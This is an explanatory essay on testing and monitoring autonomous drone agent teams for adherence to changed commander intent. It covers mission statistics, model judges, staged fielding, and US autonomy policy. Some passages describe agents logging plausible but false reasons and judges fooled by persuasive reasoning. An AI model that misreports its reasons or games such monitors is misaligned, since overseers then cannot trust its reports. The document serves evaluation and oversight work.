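If a test measured only results, evaluators would mistake luck for initiative. They would also mistake a reasonable error, such as acting on a false report from a normally reliable source, for a misreading of the commander's intent. These two failures need different remedies, because better reports would prevent the error but wouldn't help an agent that had misread its commander.

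The lead drone should log the order it is following and its reason for each change, such as "Moved three drones to sector 7 after report of collapsed school, 14:12". If the hidden record shows no such report, the testers have found an error. Even if the report exists, the lead drone may have moved the drones for another reason and cited the school because it was a plausible explanation.

Testers can check whether a drone's logged reason for a move is the real one by running the mission repeatedly with and without the report cited in the log. If the drone moves to sector 7 in 18 of 20 runs with the report and in 2 of 20 without it, the report probably caused the move. If it moves in 18 of 20 runs with the report and in 17 of 20 without it, the logged reason is probably not the real one.

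Richard and colleagues describe tools for such experiments. One records every model response, tool output and piece of retrieved data, so that testers can replay a run and change one item at a time. Another varies only an agent's memory, which could show whether an old remark about sector 7 is still affecting the drone. But a replay reproduces only what was recorded, so it can miss causes such as a faulty sensor.

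### How many missions are enough?

If a team obeys a false order with probability p in each mission, it gets through n missions without doing so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, testers need enough missions that a team with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 missions without a failure. If they allow one failure, they need 473.

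| Failure rate to rule out | Missions needed with no failures | Missions needed with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Testers have to choose a row and a column in advance. If they plan 299 missions but would extend the test to 473 if they see one failure, a team with a 1% failure rate passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

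Each claim also needs enough test missions of its own. If testers divide 299 missions equally among the seven kinds, they run about 43 of each. If none fail, they can claim an average failure rate below 1% for that mixture, but for any one kind they can rule out only rates above about 7%. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because a rescue service that handles 200 changes of purpose a year could expect two failures.

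This calculation assumes that the missions are independent. Suppose testers run 300 missions on 30 maps, ten on each, and results on the same map have a correlation of 0.5. A standard approximation divides the number of missions by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

which leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent missions. With no failures, the testers could rule out rates above about 5%, not 1%. Likewise, eight drones that run the same model in one mission don't count as eight tests.

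The system also has to stay the same throughout the test missions. If engineers update the software after mission 150, the earlier missions are evidence about the old version. Agents that keep their memories between missions also change, so the team in mission 299 is not quite the team in mission 1. Testers can reset the memories before each mission, but should reset them to a realistic state. If a coordinator changes the purpose after two hours, the agents will have two hours of search orders in their memories, and a test with empty memories would miss any failure those orders cause.

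Comparing teams or missions also takes many runs, because results vary from run to run. Suppose the team completes 80% of missions without a change of purpose and 70% with one. With 30 missions of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, so testers could easily miss the drop by chance. They would need about 290 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it, though usually fewer if they match the towns and starting positions. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the variation between runs. Testers should therefore measure how much splits vary when nothing has changed before they credit a new relay method with reducing them.

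### Who marks the missions?

For much of the testing, the hidden record and a simple script can serve as an oracle, the testers' term for a source of correct verdicts. For example, the script can use the order numbers in the log to calculate how long the team was split, and a drone's position to detect a flight over the landing site. Deciding whether a question was needless or a logged reason was sound takes more judgement, and people cannot read thousands of logs closely.

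A language model can read the agents' logs, but Richard and colleagues report serious problems with model judges. In the first benchmark with expert verdicts on agents' actions, no judge did well on every type of task. Rewording the marking instructions without changing their meaning could change a judge's verdict. When researchers changed an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, the false-positive rate rose by up to 90%. A drone with a persuasive log could therefore pass the test despite doing the wrong thing.

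One safeguard is to have the judge mark the actions before it sees the reasons. Another is to plant known failures among the logs and count how many the judge catches. If the judge misses half of all failures, 299 clean verdicts rule out only failure rates above about 2%. Richard and colleagues consider model judges better suited to exploring results and choosing which logs people should read than to certifying a system.

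### From the simulator to the field

At three hours each, 299 field missions would take almost 900 hours, and each would need aircraft, safety crews and a coordinator. Most of the missions therefore have to take place in simulation. Richard and colleagues mention staged fielding only briefly, but the stages for a rescue team could be:

1. Run all seven missions in simulation, hundreds of times each.
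2. Connect the real radios and onboard computers to the simulated town, and block or delay real messages.
3. Fly a smaller number of missions at a training site, with trained coordinators who know that orders will change but not how the team should respond.
4. Let the team follow a real rescue and record what it would do, without acting.
5. Give it reversible tasks in real rescues, with a person approving anything else.

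The field missions are too few to establish a low failure rate. Twenty missions without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%. They are mainly useful for checking the simulator. If the simulator predicts that the team will take up an order in two minutes and it takes six at the training site, the simulated results are unreliable until the testers find out why. They might find that the simulator treated each missed message as independent, when a hill was blocking every repeat. They can then correct the radio model and rerun the simulated missions.

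Having the team follow a real rescue without acting has a similar limitation. The team can show that it would have changed plans when the coordinator did, but its plans are never carried out, so later events don't reveal whether they would have worked.

### Limits and monitoring after deployment

Any practical test will miss some failures, so the team also needs limits that software enforces during the mission. A checker between the agent's decisions and the machine's controls blocks any action that breaks a rule. It can enforce "no flights within 200 metres of the landing site", because software can measure the distance, but it can't enforce "serve the coordinator's purpose". Richard and colleagues conclude that formal checks are better suited to a mission's boundaries than to its natural-language goal.

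One rule of this kind could address stale intent by barring an agent from starting an irreversible action until a teammate or the coordinator confirms that its order is still the latest. If drone five had been out of contact, this rule would have stopped it from giving away its kit under the old order, but someone who needed the kit would not have received it. Commanders can write exceptions in advance. Testers should include both cases and check that the software removes a rule when the coordinator withdraws it.

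Monitoring continues the test after deployment. Software can compare the team's current behaviour with a baseline and raise an alarm when they differ, but behaviour also changes when the team's purpose does. The monitor therefore needs a baseline for each kind of mission and, like a supervising agent, has to track which order is in force. If a baseline keeps adjusting to recent behaviour, the monitor can miss a slow decline.

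Richard and colleagues suggest catching slow changes by keeping a frozen copy of the certified system and replaying a sample of real inputs through it. If the working team now takes three minutes to adopt an order that the frozen copy adopts in one, the team's accumulated memory may be responsible. A large enough difference could trigger new tests, although nobody has yet established how large it should be.

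Corrections to the memory need testing too. Richard and colleagues propose measuring whether a correction reaches every copy of the corrected entry, and every conclusion drawn from that entry, within the time the mission allows. Testers could plant a false road closure, withdraw it, and count how many machines still avoid the road ten minutes later.

Monitors should record how often commanders reject the team's proposals, and why. Planting an obviously bad proposal in an exercise would help show whether a coordinator who approves nearly every proposal is still reading them.

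### What the official rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It excludes unarmed vehicles, so it does not apply to the earthquake team. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may leave out decision-support software such as Agent Network. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

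For weapons, the directive requires realistic testing against adaptive enemies, including analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour. A weapon must complete its attack within limits on time, area and other factors that are consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement when military need is urgent.

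The requirement to stop or seek input comes close to forbidding action on outdated intent, but the directive sets no specific test for whether a weapon detects a change in its commander's intentions. The directive also requires commanders to use weapons in line with their testing and approval, and a substantially different set of missions can require a new review. An officer who gives an armed team a new purpose mid-operation could therefore take it beyond the missions it was tested for. If the assurance case states those missions precisely, the software can warn the officer when this happens.

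The directive also requires testing after changes to the system, and monitoring for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. It is less clear how this applies to an agent whose memory has changed but whose software has not. Richard and colleagues found that official practice ties repeat testing to declared software releases and has no method for setting a new baseline when behaviour changes without a release. They also found that monitoring is more mature for data than for agents' behaviour.

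These rules are being revised. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline was 3 September, but no reissued text could be found as of early December.

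A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that he was concerned a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and of enemies who might deliberately trigger such incidents in hastily fielded systems. The false-order mission would test one way an enemy could do this to an agent team.

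The White House also ordered officials to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing national-security AI, and to plan a test range. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed, but gives no time limit for the correction. A team that took ten minutes to adopt a new order might count as controllable, so the test methods need to state how quickly a correction must take effect. If the methods keep the goal fixed throughout each test, a team could pass every test without anyone checking whether it would follow a new order.
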